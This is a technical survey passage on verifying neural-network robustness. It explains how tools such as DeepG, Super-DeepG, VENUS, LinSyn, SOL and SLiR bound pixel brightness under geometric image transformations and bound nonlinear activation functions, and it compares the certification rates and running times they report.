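Rotating an image changes almost every pixel, but all the changes depend on one number, the angle. Scaling and shearing also have one parameter each, and translation has two. A verifier can therefore bound each pixel's brightness by a linear function of these parameters and continue backsubstitution past the pixels to the parameters. Terms from different pixels that involve the same parameter can then cancel, as the shared input did in the small network from the first section.

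### How a pixel gets its brightness

To compute one pixel of the transformed image, a program works backwards. It applies the inverse transformation to the pixel's coordinates (x, y), which gives the point of the original image that ends up there. For coordinates measured from the image's centre, Cohen and colleagues list these source points:

| Transformation | Source point of the pixel at (x, y) |
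|---|---|
| Rotation by θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Scaling by λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shearing by m | (x − my, y) |
| Translation by (v₁, v₂) | (x − v₁, y − v₂) |

The source point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it, each with the weight

(1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).

If the transformation also changes contrast and brightness, the program multiplies the result by a number α and adds a number β.

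The brightness is a nonlinear function of the angle because the source point follows an arc and because the two factors of each weight multiply. Its slope can also change abruptly where the source point enters a new group of four pixels. Shearing is simpler because the source point moves along a row at constant speed, so the brightness curve consists of straight pieces and only the abrupt changes in slope make it hard to bound.

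### One pixel under rotation

As an example, a 5 × 5 pixel image has coordinates from −2 to 2. The pixels in the row y = −1 are white (1) and all others are black (0). We rotate the image by an angle θ between 0° and 60° and follow the pixel at (2, 0). Its source point, (2 cos θ, −2 sin θ), moves from (2, 0) to (1, −1.73) as θ increases.

At 20°, the source point is (1.88, −0.68). The white pixels next to it, (1, −1) and (2, −1), have weights 0.12 × 0.68 and 0.88 × 0.68, so the brightness is 0.68. In general it is

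- 2 sin θ up to 30°
- 2 − 2 sin θ from 30° to 60°

The pixel brightens until the source point crosses the white row at 30°, then darkens to 0.27. At the peak, the slope changes from 1.73 to −1.73 per radian. (If the pixel at (2, −1) were black too, the brightness up to 30° would be (2 − 2 cos θ) · 2 sin θ, which shows the product of the two factors.)

Samples at 0°, 20°, 40° and 60° have the values 0, 0.684, 0.714 and 0.268. The lower fit joins the first sample to the last and is already sound. The upper fit passes through the two middle samples and is 0.654 + 0.0015θ, with θ in degrees. At 30° the brightness peaks at 1 but the upper line is at 0.699, so the maximum violation is 0.301.

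### DeepG

DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) introduced the combination of a sampled fit with a Lipschitz correction. Earlier work bounded each operation of the transformation separately with intervals, which loosened the bounds at every step. DeepG instead treats the whole chain from transformation parameters to pixel brightness as one function. It splits the parameter range into boxes. For every pixel and box, it fits a lower and an upper line to random samples and corrects both by branch and bound, as earlier sections describe. A network verifier then takes the bounds for all pixels and must prove that the label holds throughout every box.

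The correction needs a bound on the slope of the violation function, which DeepG computes with interval arithmetic. In the example, the brightness changes by 1 or −1 per unit of vertical movement, depending on which side of the white row the source point is on. The source point moves down by 1 to 2 units per radian, so the slope of the brightness is between −2 and 2 over the whole range.

These intervals also speed up the search. If a slope has the same sign throughout a cell, the maximum must be on the cell's edge, so DeepG discards the rest of the cell. In the example, the first evaluation, at 30°, gives a violation of 0.301 and an upper bound of 1.39. The search then splits the range in half. Between 0° and 30° the brightness rises by at least 1.73 per radian, much faster than the line, so the violation is largest at 30°. Between 30° and 60° the brightness falls while the line rises, so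 the violation is again largest at 30°. Both cells shrink to 30°, and the search ends with the exact maximum.

When there are several parameters, DeepG cuts a box along the side with the largest product of length and slope bound, as in the previous section. Balunović and colleagues report that these refinements made the search converge faster than the standard method.

Ignoring the tolerance, the corrected upper line is 0.954 + 0.0015θ. It touches the peak, which lies at the centre of the range, so no sound line has a smaller gap. But the constant 1 has the same height at the centre and therefore the same gap, so one upper line does no better than an interval for this pixel. In general, DeepG reaches the optimum only in the limit of many samples and a small ε.

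### DeepG's certification rates

Balunović and colleagues took 100 test images per dataset and discarded those that the network misclassified before any transformation. They compared DeepG's bounds with interval bounds, using the same verifier and boxes for both. They also attacked each image with 100 random transformations. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The following table gives some of their results.

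| Dataset and transformation | Attack succeeded | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

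In the last row, about 40% of the images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Some may have a harmful transformation that 100 random attempts missed, and others may be robust but need tighter bounds to be certified.

Balunović and colleagues also tried a more careful version of the old approach, deriving linear bounds for the additions and multiplications inside a transformation and combining them step by step. For a translation of a quarter of a pixel, this certified 14% of images, while DeepG certified 90% and intervals certified none. For shearing by 10%, it certified 12%, while DeepG certified 38% and intervals again certified none.

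Certification rates depend heavily on how the network was trained. For translations of up to two pixels, DeepG certified 12% of digits on a network with standard training, and random attacks succeeded on 52%. Adding randomly translated images to the training data raised the certified share to 46.5%. Combining these images with training against adversarial pixel noise raised the share to 77%. The noise training probably helps because the verifier has to allow for the gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds, which acts like noise.

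For large networks, computing the bounds took a small part of the running time. Balunović and colleagues certified rotations of up to 2 degrees on two CIFAR-10 networks with 312,000 and 558,000 neurons. The pixel bounds took 25 seconds to compute on average, while the verifier took 528 and 1,652 seconds per image. On the smaller network, DeepG certified 91.1% of images and intervals certified 1.3%. The larger network had special training for interval verification, which had reduced its ordinary accuracy to 40.2%. On that network, DeepG certified 82.2% of images and intervals certified 77.8%.

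### Bounds with several pieces

An upper bound needs at least two lines to follow a peak, so Batten and colleagues use the minimum of several lines as the upper bound and the maximum of several lines as the lower bound. Finding the best set of lines is difficult because the part of the range that each line covers depends on all the others. They therefore fix the parts in advance and solve a separate linear program for each. Each program minimises the mean distance over the samples in its own part, but its constraints cover the samples in the whole range.

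The constraints have to cover the whole range because a verifier applies all the pieces at once. In the example, a lower line fitted only to the samples from 0° to 30° would run from 0 to 1. Extended to 60°, it would give a lower bound of 2, although the true brightness is 0.27. When every piece is valid over the whole range, the bounds are a longer list of linear inequalities, such as "brightness ≥ piece 1" and "brightness ≥ piece 2". The points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities form a convex set, so a verifier that accepts linear constraints on its inputs can use the bounds directly.

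Batten and colleagues prove that the separate programs give the best possible sampled fit if the range is divided well. For two pieces, they use a heuristic to choose the division. They first fit one line below the samples and one above, then split the range for the upper bound at the sample farthest above the lower line. In the example, with samples every 10°, that sample is the peak at 30°. The left-hand piece passes through the samples at 10° and 20° and needs a shift of only 0.002. The right-hand piece, the chord from the peak to the last sample, is already sound.

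The average distance between the upper bound and the brightness falls from 0.44 to 0.02. The lower bound does not improve, because a maximum of lines is convex and the single lower line already follows the chord, which is the highest convex function below this curve. Adding more pieces brings the bounds closer to the curve's convex hull, which still includes all the empty space under the peak.

This agrees with what Batten and colleagues observed on real images. Two pieces helped most for curves that rise and fall with one sharp corner. For curves with many corners, the two pieces had more similar slopes, so the bound was almost a single line. The relative advantage in area grew for rotations up to 15 degrees, but for scaling it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined.

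### What two pieces add in practice

Batten and colleagues tested 50 randomly chosen MNIST images, using two pieces per bound, a tolerance of 0.01 and a limit of 30 minutes per image. Their verifier, VENUS, encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, so given enough time it solves every query exactly for the pixel bounds it receives. The table shows the share of images it verified.

| Network | Transformation | One line per side | Two pieces |
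|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Convolutional | Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Convolutional | Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Convolutional | Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |
| Two layers | Rotation, 5° | 26% | 28% |
| Two layers | Shearing, 0.2 | 20% | 26% |
| Two layers | Scaling, 1.1 | 24% | 24% |
| Two layers | Translation, 0.1 | 16% | 16% |

The gains on the convolutional network are large partly because of the time limit, and a longer limit might have narrowed them. With one line per side, VENUS settled only 22% of the rotation queries within the 30-minute limit. With two pieces it settled 48%, and the average time fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because the tighter bounds saved more search time than the extra constraints added.

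On the two-layer network, VENUS settled every query, so the time limit did not affect the results. Batten and colleagues attribute the small difference there to the small transformations they used, for which the pixel curves are almost straight, and to the small number of layers over which looseness can accumulate. The extra pieces also slowed verification, from 0.7 to 3.7 seconds for a rotation and from 1.1 to 51 seconds for a scaling.

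The same results show that a counterexample from such a verifier needs checking. With one line per side, VENUS reported counterexamples for 74% of the rotated images on the two-layer network. With two pieces, it reported them for 72%, and the verified share rose by the same two points, which is one image. The proof for that image rules out any real rotation changing its label, so the earlier counterexample must be a picture that satisfies the linear bounds but that no rotation produces. For shearing, this happened with three images.

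Batten and colleagues changed the verifier as well as the bounds, so differences between their results and DeepG's published rates may not come from the bounds alone. To separate the two effects, they also ran VENUS with single lines.

| Benchmark | DeepG | Single lines, VENUS | Two pieces, VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shearing | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

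On CIFAR-10, the verifier accounts for 10.8 of the 11.8 percentage points, partly because it can use the fact that brightness stays between 0 and 1. The second piece adds the other point. These benchmarks divide the parameter range into boxes, four for CIFAR-10 and ten for MNIST, and a second piece does little to improve the bound on a pixel curve when the box is small.

### Splitting the range or adding pieces

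Instead of adding pieces, the verifier can divide the range. In the example, it could handle the angles from 0° to 30° and from 30° to 60° separately, with the best sound lines for each half. The table gives the average distance between the lower and upper bounds.

| Bounds for the example pixel | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Constants 0 and 1 | 1.00 |
| One line per side | 0.87 |
| Two upper pieces | 0.44 |
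| Range split at 30°, one line per side in each half | 0.03 |

Splitting does so much better because the lower bound in each half only has to be valid for the angles in that half, so it can follow the peak too. The bounds for the two halves together no longer describe a convex set, so the verifier has to run twice.

Batten and colleagues prefer piecewise linear bounds because extra pieces require a few more small linear programs but only one call to the verifier, and a call to VENUS can take many minutes. But Cohen and colleagues use a faster verifier, and their system, Super-DeepG, keeps single linear bounds. It also replaces DeepG's branch and bound with an even grid of cells, which needs more evaluations, but a GPU can do them all at once.

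For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, they report the following.

| Method | Width of each interval | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces, VENUS | 6° | 91% | 28.3 s |
| Single lines, Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Single lines, Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 s |

The network classifies 98% of these images correctly without rotation, so the result in the last row is the highest possible. Certifying with 1-degree intervals and the original settings took 8.54 seconds. But on such short intervals, ten samples and 250 cells did as well as 1,000 samples and 14,500 cells, and cut the time to 0.40 seconds.

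The running times are not directly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues could not run the piecewise code and took its figures from the earlier paper, which used a different verifier and no GPU. Their headline speedup of 526 times over DeepG needs similar caution, since DeepG ran on an older processor. The certified shares are better evidence. Using two pieces raised the share by 5 points at a width of 6 degrees, while using narrower intervals raised it by 12.

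Splitting the parameter range takes more verifier calls when a transformation has more parameters. For translations of up to one pixel horizontally and vertically, Super-DeepG split the range into squares with sides of 0.2 pixels, which requires 100 verifier calls per image. It certified 98% of digits in 1.34 seconds. A transformation with four parameters, each split into ten intervals, would need 10,000 calls.

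Larger images also need finer splitting. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images against rotations of up to 5 degrees, while the network's ordinary accuracy was 59%. Each image required 500 calls, on intervals of 0.02 degrees, and took 3.73 seconds. Cohen and colleagues used a network with no special training for rotations. On the same network, a faster verifier that bounds each operation with intervals certified at most 10% of the images before it ran out of memory.

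### Camera motion

A real camera can also turn sideways, which changes the shape of a traffic sign in the picture because one edge is now farther away than the other. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the piecewise method to such changes of perspective. A homography maps one view of a flat surface to another, and it gives each pixel's source point as a formula in the camera's position and orientation.

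For a sideways turn by an angle ψ, called yaw, their formula for the source point's horizontal coordinate simplifies to

x_c + f · tan(ψ + β),

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, x_c is the horizontal coordinate of the image's centre, and β is the angle between the pixel's line of sight and the camera's axis. The tangent is infinite at 90°, so no Lipschitz constant exists on a range in which ψ + β reaches that angle. Durand and colleagues found that this would take a turn of at least 72 degrees in their datasets, far more than the turns they verify. On the permitted range, they compute the steepest slope of the source coordinates from a short list of candidate angles that includes both ends.

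They also improved the piecewise code. On ordinary rotations, the new version was up to 89% faster on average, and its bounds were up to 7% tighter. Certification rates for camera motion are still low. With yaw between 0 and 5 degrees, VENUS certified 25% of the MNIST images and 7% of the CIFAR-10 images. With roll, which is rotation in the image plane, it certified 61% of the MNIST images and 69% of the CIFAR-10 images. It certified no traffic sign images for any of the six motions they tried.

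These figures come from one set of bounds for the whole range, and they fall quickly as the range grows.

| Largest yaw angle | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Loose bounds probably cause some of that decline, since the pixel curves bend more over a wider range. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range. Super-DeepG's results suggest that splitting would raise the rates, at least where the network is actually robust.

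The problem also depends on what value the program gives a pixel whose source point lies outside the original image. Black is the usual choice, but it creates a hard border that would not appear in a real camera image. Reflecting the image at its edges instead raised the share of images certified from 34% to 42% on CIFAR-10 with yaw up to 2.5 degrees, but made no difference on the traffic signs.

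The most practical test used a pilot-assistance classifier that detects whether the runway is visible. VENUS certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The low rates are not surprising because the network was not trained for robustness, but these tolerances are far smaller than the movements of an aircraft on approach. The method also assumes a flat scene and an unobstructed view, which is reasonable for a runway or a road sign but not for a street full of pedestrians.

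*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) addresses the limitation of transforming the whole picture at once by allowing several transformations to act on several objects in the same view, as happens when a vehicle steers by camera.

### Searching the network's output directly

A program can also treat the network's final score as a function of the transformation parameters, such as the rotation angle, and search for its lowest value instead of bounding every pixel. The search has one or two variables, however large the network is, and the program only has to run the network on transformed images. GeoRobust, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, searches for the worst combination of transformations in this way.

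Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, apply the idea to much larger networks. Their method, H²V, follows a curve that fills the parameter box, turning a search over several parameters into a search over one. A function that is Lipschitz continuous on the box can change faster along this curve, so they use a weaker condition, Hölder continuity, which limits the change to a constant times a power of the distance. They report results for image networks with up to 152 layers, vision transformers and video classifiers.

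The program can derive a valid Lipschitz constant for a pixel from the interpolation formula, but valid constants for a deep network are usually far too large to be useful, as the TinyImageNet results in the section on Lipschitz constants showed. H²V therefore estimates its constant and refines it during the search. If the estimate is too small, the search can settle on the wrong minimum and report a network as robust when it is not. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give conditions under which this cannot happen, and they found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks even outside those conditions. Cohen and colleagues still class the method as unsound.

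## Bounding activation functions: Lipschitz margins compared with other corrections

A network usually applies the same activation function at every neuron, and only the interval [l, u] changes, whereas the brightness of a rotated pixel follows a different formula for every pixel of every image. Developers can therefore put more work into that one function, and there are several alternatives to a Lipschitz margin. The correction still has to be fast, because each neuron needs its own pair of lines and the handwritten-digit networks in most of the comparisons below have 2,608 neurons.

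### Evaluating the critical points

A smooth violation function has zero slope at any maximum inside the interval, so the maximum violation of a line with slope m is either at an end of the interval or at a point where f′(x) = m. When a formula gives all these critical points, Kern and colleagues evaluate the violation at each of them and at the ends. In the running example, f′(x) = m becomes 2x = 1, whose only solution is x = 1/2. The violations at 0, 1/2 and 1 are −2/9, 1/36 and −2/9, so the margin is exactly 1/36, and calculating it requires no Lipschitz constant or search.

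They give formulas for more than a dozen functions. For the sigmoid σ, the function σ(x) − mx has at most two critical points for any slope m. For functions made of several pieces, the points where the pieces meet must also be checked. The function sin x − mx can have a local maximum in every period, but for m > 0 each is 2πm lower than the one before, so only the first in the interval needs checking.

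The approach also works for some functions of two variables, such as σ(x)·tanh(y), which Ryou and colleagues bound in PROVER, their verifier for recurrent networks. Suppose the fitted plane has slope a in x and slope b in y, and write s for σ(x) and t for tanh(y). If the maximum violation is inside the box, the slopes of the function and the plane agree there:

s(1 − s)t = a and s(1 − t²) = b.

Eliminating t gives s(s − b)(1 − s)² = a², which has at most four solutions. On each edge of the box, one variable is constant, which leaves a quadratic equation. Including the four corners, there are at most 16 points to evaluate. Another product of functions would need its own derivation. Kern and colleagues make the same criticism of PROVER and DeepG, whose correction procedures they describe as typically tailored to individual functions.

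GELU, Swish (x·σ(x)) and Mish have no such formula. A numerical root finder could replace the formula only if it provably found every solution, because the maximum might be at one it missed.

### Checking a guessed shift with a solver

LinSyn, the tool of Paulsen and Wang, estimates the shift and then uses a solver to prove that it is large enough. It fits a line to evenly spaced samples and estimates the maximum violation with a fast local search. The estimate is usually within 10⁻⁸ of the true value, but this is not guaranteed. LinSyn therefore shifts the line by the estimate plus a little more than 10⁻⁶ and checks the result with dReal, a solver for constraints that involve nonlinear functions. If dReal cannot confirm that the line is sound, LinSyn shifts it by another 10⁻⁶ and runs dReal again.

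dReal looks for a point where the shifted line clears the function by no more than a small number δ, which Paulsen and Wang set to 10⁻⁷. It divides the interval into cells and bounds the clearance in each. If it can rule out every cell, the line is sound. If it reaches a cell too small to divide, it reports a possible solution, which may be false. Even a perfect guess therefore needs some extra room, or dReal will reject it. In the running example, a successful guess gives a margin of 1/36 + 0.0000012, far tighter than any of the Lipschitz margins calculated from four samples.

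This method also uses branch and bound, but with interval arithmetic on the function's formula in place of a Lipschitz constant. Like a Lipschitz margin, plain interval arithmetic can give loose bounds. For a cell of half-width h around x = 1/2, it bounds the two occurrences of x in x − 2/9 − x² separately, which gives an upper bound of 1/36 + 2h − h² on the violation. This is nearly the same as a Lipschitz margin with L = 2, where the slopes of the line and the function add up instead of cancelling. Confirming a clearance of one millionth this way would take about 3,000 cells, but Paulsen and Wang report that the whole process typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines.

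The method depends on a good first guess. If the local search stopped at a lower peak and missed the maximum violation by 0.01, dReal would have to reject about 10,000 shifts before accepting one. Paulsen and Wang argue that activation functions typically have few local extremes, which is reasonable for GELU. A pixel's brightness curve can have many corners, so the search would be much more likely to stop at a lower peak.

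dReal also needs the function's formula, in terms of operations it supports. For any other operation, someone must supply a rule that encloses its values on an interval. A Lipschitz margin needs only sampled values and a valid constant, though the formula is usually where the constant comes from.

### Correcting a learned formula in advance

LinSyn synthesizes its linear bounds from scratch for every neuron. A later paper, *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022), does this work before verification begins. It produces a function that takes l and u and returns a line, so the verifier only has to look up the right formula and evaluate it.

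They divide the possible intervals into groups and give each group a template, which is either the chord between the ends of the interval or a tangent. A small neural network or a linear regression, trained on examples of good lines, predicts where the tangent should touch the function. The predicted line is not guaranteed to bound the function, so they add a constant shift to each template. To set the shift, they use IbexOpt, a global optimizer based on interval arithmetic, to compute a rigorous upper bound on the violation at every point of every interval in the group.

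A group's constant must be large enough for the worst interval in the group. Suppose a template used a lowered chord as the lower bound for x², which is a poor choice but easy to calculate. The chord over [l, u] must be lowered by (u − l)²/4. For a group with l between 0 and 1 and u between 1 and 2, the constant must be 1, because the group includes [0, 2]. The interval [0.9, 1.1] is in the same group but needs a shift of only 0.01.

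Kern and colleagues found this problem in practice. For Mish, one group contains every interval that starts between −9 and −8 and ends between −1 and 0, and the shared shift makes some of its upper lines much looser than necessary. In other cases, the shift was small but the predicted tangent point was poor. The templates cover only intervals within [−10, 10], and for other intervals the method breaks the function into simpler operations instead.

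The following table compares the requirements of these corrections with those of SOL and SLiR, the two methods that use Lipschitz constants. Here ε is SOL's tolerance and V is the length of the interval.

| Correction | What it requires | How often it runs | Margin beyond the maximum violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical points (SLiR, exact mode) | A formula for every point with a given slope | For every line | 0 |
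| dReal (LinSyn) | The function's formula | For every line | About 10⁻⁶ |
| IbexOpt (learned templates) | The function's formula and a range of intervals | Once per function | Depends on the interval |
| Lipschitz thresholds (SOL) | A constant for the function, preferably also one for its gradient | For every line | At most ε/V |
| Lipschitz search (SLiR, envelope mode) | A constant for the function | Once per layer for each image | Up to about 0.0002 |

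### How much tightness a certificate needs

Biktairov and Deshmukh compared SOL with LinSyn on six image classifiers. The task was to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 8/255 of its range for MNIST, or 1/255 for CIFAR-10. Their baseline was AutoLiRPA, a verification framework that breaks an unfamiliar activation function into simpler operations, bounds each one and combines the results. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each method certified, and the total time. LogLog is the function 1 − e^(−eˣ).

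| Network | Decomposition | LinSyn | SOL, ε = 10⁻³ | SOL, ε = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 1%, 230 s | 72%, 430 s | 73%, 100 s | 73%, 310 s |
| MNIST, LogLog | 0%, 23 s | 23%, 450 s | 23%, 96 s | 24%, 300 s |
| MNIST, Swish | 34%, 9 s | 76%, 410 s | 76%, 100 s | 76%, 290 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0%, 700 s | 31%, 580 s | 31%, 150 s | 31%, 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, LogLog | 59%, 50 s | 69%, 360 s | 69%, 87 s | 69%, 160 s |
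| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3%, 35 s | 35%, 550 s | 37%, 150 s | 37%, 340 s |

With the loosest tolerance, SOL certified at least as many images as LinSyn in about a quarter of the time. In the counts that Kern and colleagues give for the same benchmarks, the two never differ by more than one image.

Tightening ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ made SOL take two to three times as long. The percentage certified rose by one point on one network and did not change on the other five. The average width of the computed output bounds shrank by less than 1%. The gains were small because SOL's lines at ε = 10⁻³ are already close to the best sound lines. For GELU on [−3, 3], the best sound lines are x/2 and x/2 + 1.496, which enclose an area of 8.98. SOL's two lines add at most 0.002 to that area, or 0.02%. The remaining looseness comes from using straight lines, so no correction can remove it.

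SOL and LinSyn certified almost the same images, which is further evidence that such small differences hardly matter. On random intervals, SOL's lines with ε = 10⁻⁵ were about ten times closer to the best possible gap than LinSyn's, and SOL computed them in a third of the time. LinSyn's margin is only about a millionth too large, so most of its excess gap probably comes from the slope of the line, which it fits only once, to an evenly spaced sample.

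Replacing decomposition with either method made the output bounds two to five times narrower. Paulsen and Wang explain the difference with Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]. AutoLiRPA first encloses σ(x) between two lines and then bounds the product of x and σ(x), as if they were only loosely related. The result is

−0.15x − 0.495 ≤ Swish(x) ≤ 0.825x + 0.96.

At the centre, x = 2, these lines are 3.41 apart, while the best sound lines are 0.85 apart. Most of the extra gap comes from the lower line, which has the value −0.80 there, compared with 1.76 for Swish.

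Decomposition loses little precision when the factors are unrelated. Paulsen and Wang also tested LSTMs that classify film reviews as positive or negative. LSTMs are recurrent networks that multiply activation functions of different inputs, as in σ(x)·tanh(y). With the usual sigmoid and tanh, decomposition certified 93% of the reviews in 37 seconds, while LinSyn certified 91% in 1,074 seconds. When LogLog replaced the standard functions, decomposition certified only 16% and LinSyn 82%.

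### One envelope for every slope

All these methods minimize the gap at each neuron separately. As the first section showed, the line with the smallest gap does not always give the tightest bound on the network's output. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes to tighten that bound directly. It computes the bound, works out how it would change with each slope, moves all the slopes slightly in the direction that tightens it, and repeats.

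Every new slope needs a new sound offset, so this is a bad match for methods that prove soundness one line at a time. In the tests of Kern and colleagues, one pass of LinSyn over the images for the MNIST network with GELU took 1,345 seconds. Optimizing the slopes takes 40 steps, 20 for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper. Repeating LinSyn at each step would take about 15 hours. (Their LinSyn times are uncertain, because they had to replace one of its software libraries.)

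SLiR avoids the repetition by computing every offset from the shifted chords described earlier, which it proves sound only once. The chords cover the widest range of inputs that any neuron in the layer can receive, and each is as long as possible while its error stays below about 0.0001. Shifting them down gives a lower envelope of the function, and shifting them up gives an upper envelope.

Computing an offset is quick because the difference between a straight piece and a straight line is largest at one end of the piece. A lower line that stays below the lower envelope also stays below the function. The number of Lipschitz searches depends on the number of chords, not neurons, which helps in wide layers.

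For the square on [0, 1], take the three chords between the usual four samples. Each chord is too high by at most 1/36, so the lower envelope consists of

- x/3 − 1/36 on [0, 1/3]
- x − 1/4 on [1/3, 2/3]
- 5x/3 − 25/36 on [2/3, 1]

For slope 1, the highest offset that keeps the line below all three pieces is −1/4, which gives the tangent x − 1/4, the best line found earlier. For slope 1/2, the envelope gives x/2 − 1/12, while the exact offset is −1/16. The line is 0.021 lower than necessary, but it is sound, and finding it required no further evaluations of the square function.

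In the small network from the first section, this is enough to prove y ≥ −0.6. With slope 1 for the lower line of h₁, backsubstitution gives only y ≥ −0.75. If the optimizer moves that slope to 1/2, the bound becomes

y ≥ x₁/2 − 1/12 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = −1/12 − x₂/2 ≥ −0.583.

The exact offset would give −0.5625, so the loose margin costs 0.021 and the better slope gains 0.167.

### Keeping the optimizer away from useless slopes

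Every slope now gives a sound line, but many of these lines are looser than necessary. For the square, the lowest sound upper line with slope 1.5 passes through (0, 0) and lies above the chord, which has slope 1, everywhere except at x = 0. Every other slope also gives a looser upper line than the chord, so there is no need to optimize the slope of this line.

Kern and colleagues prove that this holds in general. An upper line with a higher slope than every part of the convex hull's upper edge is never better than some line with that edge's highest slope, and the same is true of slopes below the edge's lowest. They therefore restrict each slope to the range found on the hull and estimate that range from sampled points. A poor estimate can make the bound looser but not unsound, because the offset is valid for any slope.

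The permitted range of slopes can be narrow. For one interval of LogLog, it runs from 0.057 to 0.125, and a step of ordinary size could overshoot it. SLiR therefore adjusts a parameter θ instead of the slope, and uses a sigmoid to convert θ into a slope within the range. Without the restriction or the conversion, the bounds for one CIFAR-10 network became sharply worse after the first step.

### Results against α-CROWN

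Kern and colleagues tested GELU, LogLog, Mish, Swish, LiSHT (x·tanh(x)) and AtanSq (arctan(x)² − x) on 100 images each. The table shows how many MNIST images each method certified. The first row counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound method can certify more.

| Method | AtanSq | GELU | LiSHT | LogLog | Mish | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 88 | 92 | 95 | 85 | 92 | 86 |
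| LinSyn | – | 72 | – | 23 | – | 76 |
| SOL | – | 73 | – | 24 | – | 76 |
| Learned templates | 16 | 70 | 11 | – | 28 | 74 |
| α-CROWN, starting slopes | 1 | 64 | 0 | failed | 0 | 34 |
| α-CROWN, optimized | 3 | 70 | 9 | failed | 6 | 47 |
| SLiR, starting slopes | 18 | 72 | 81 | 23 | 63 | 76 |
| SLiR, optimized | 25 | 75 | 86 | 32 | 66 | 76 |

The difference is small for GELU, where α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation, and very large for LiSHT and Mish. The paper's headline figure of up to 7.8 times as many verified properties matches the LiSHT result, with 86 images verified against 11 for the learned templates. α-CROWN verifies 9 on the same network.

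LiSHT, x·tanh(x), shows why optimizing slopes cannot fix the loose bounds caused by decomposition. Its two factors always have the same sign, so it is never negative. On [−1, 1], the best sound lower line is 0 at x = 0, but the standard linear bounds for a product give a lower line of −0.76 or less there, whatever slopes the verifier chooses for tanh.

On the five networks that α-CROWN could handle, it certified a total of 99 images with its starting slopes and 135 after optimizing them. SLiR certified 310 before optimization and 328 after. SLiR was thus ahead before any optimization, and most of its advantage comes from bounding each activation function as a whole. SOL and LinSyn do this too, and for the three functions they support, SLiR's starting slopes did no better than SOL's lines. Optimization put SLiR ahead by two images on GELU and eight on LogLog.

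On CIFAR-10, optimizing SLiR's slopes added at most two certified images on any network. Kern and colleagues suggest that the intervals there may be narrower, which would leave less choice of slope. SLiR certified 21 images for GELU and 20 for Mish, compared with α-CROWN's 14 and 1. For Swish, SLiR certified 23 and SOL certified 24. On the LiSHT network, no method that could handle LiSHT certified any images, although the attack had failed on 56.

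SLiR is slower than α-CROWN in most cases. Including optimization, it took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on MNIST, except for Mish, where it took 6,213 seconds and α-CROWN took 16,172. α-CROWN is slower on Mish because decomposing the function produces so many small operations that the network becomes much deeper in effect. With only the starting slopes, SLiR took 19 to 123 times as long because it first has to build the envelope and search for good slopes. For GELU, it took 647 seconds instead of 6.7 and verified eight more images than α-CROWN. α-CROWN needed 3,488 seconds of optimization to verify six more than it did with its starting slopes.

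### Tighter margins or better slopes

Kern and colleagues also ran SLiR with some of its refinements switched off. The table shows the total number of images certified across the six MNIST networks.

| Version of SLiR | Starting slopes | Optimized slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 333 | 360 |
| Basic Lipschitz margins | 331 | 356 |
| Slopes not restricted to the hull | 326 | 340 |
| Slopes adjusted directly, without θ | 333 | 346 |

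The version with basic margins lacks the local constants and the tighter bound described earlier, which together verified only four more images out of 360. Optimizing the slopes verified 27 more, but removing either the hull restriction or the conversion from θ from SLiR lost about half of that gain. Removing the hull restriction reduced the total time after optimization by about 30%, because SLiR otherwise recomputes the hulls at every step.

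The choice of valid margin still matters. Even the basic version of SLiR searches with the same tight tolerance, so the comparison is probably between good margins that differ only slightly. The margins of 1/6 and 1/2 in the running example would have ruined the result.

The exact mode is the limiting case of the margin. Kern and colleagues compared it with the envelope on MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using activation functions whose critical points are given by a formula. (ELU equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 otherwise.) The table shows the results after optimization.

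| Method | Sigmoid | Tanh | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 33, 3,185 s | 20, 3,579 s | not supported |
| SLiR, envelope | 31, 5,942 s | 21, 11,364 s | 64, 7,137 s |
| SLiR, exact | 33, 4,966 s | 21, 4,953 s | 64, 4,730 s |

Exact offsets certified two more images for the sigmoid and no additional images for the other two functions. With the starting slopes, both modes certified the same number of images on all three networks. Two images are too few to show whether the difference came from the envelope's extra margin or from the optimizer taking a different path.

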